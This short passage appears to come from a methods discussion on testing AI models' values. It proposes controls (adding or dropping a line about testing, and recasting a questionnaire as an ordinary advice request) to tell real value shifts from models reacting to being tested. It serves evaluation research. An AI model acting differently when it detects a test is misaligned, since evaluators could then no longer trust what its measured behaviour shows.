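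The evaluator should test both versions with and without a line about testing, which is an easy control. It works less well for questionnaires, because a request to rate a stranger's portrait from 1 to 6 already looks like a test. A better control is to build the same value conflict into an ordinary request, such as a user asking for help deciding whether to move in with an ailing parent. Both versions need both the questionnaire and the ordinary request, because changing the task can also affect the answers. A shift that appears only in the questionnaire may reflect a new reaction to tests or to the questionnaire format, and further trials with and without the line about testing could help separate the two.
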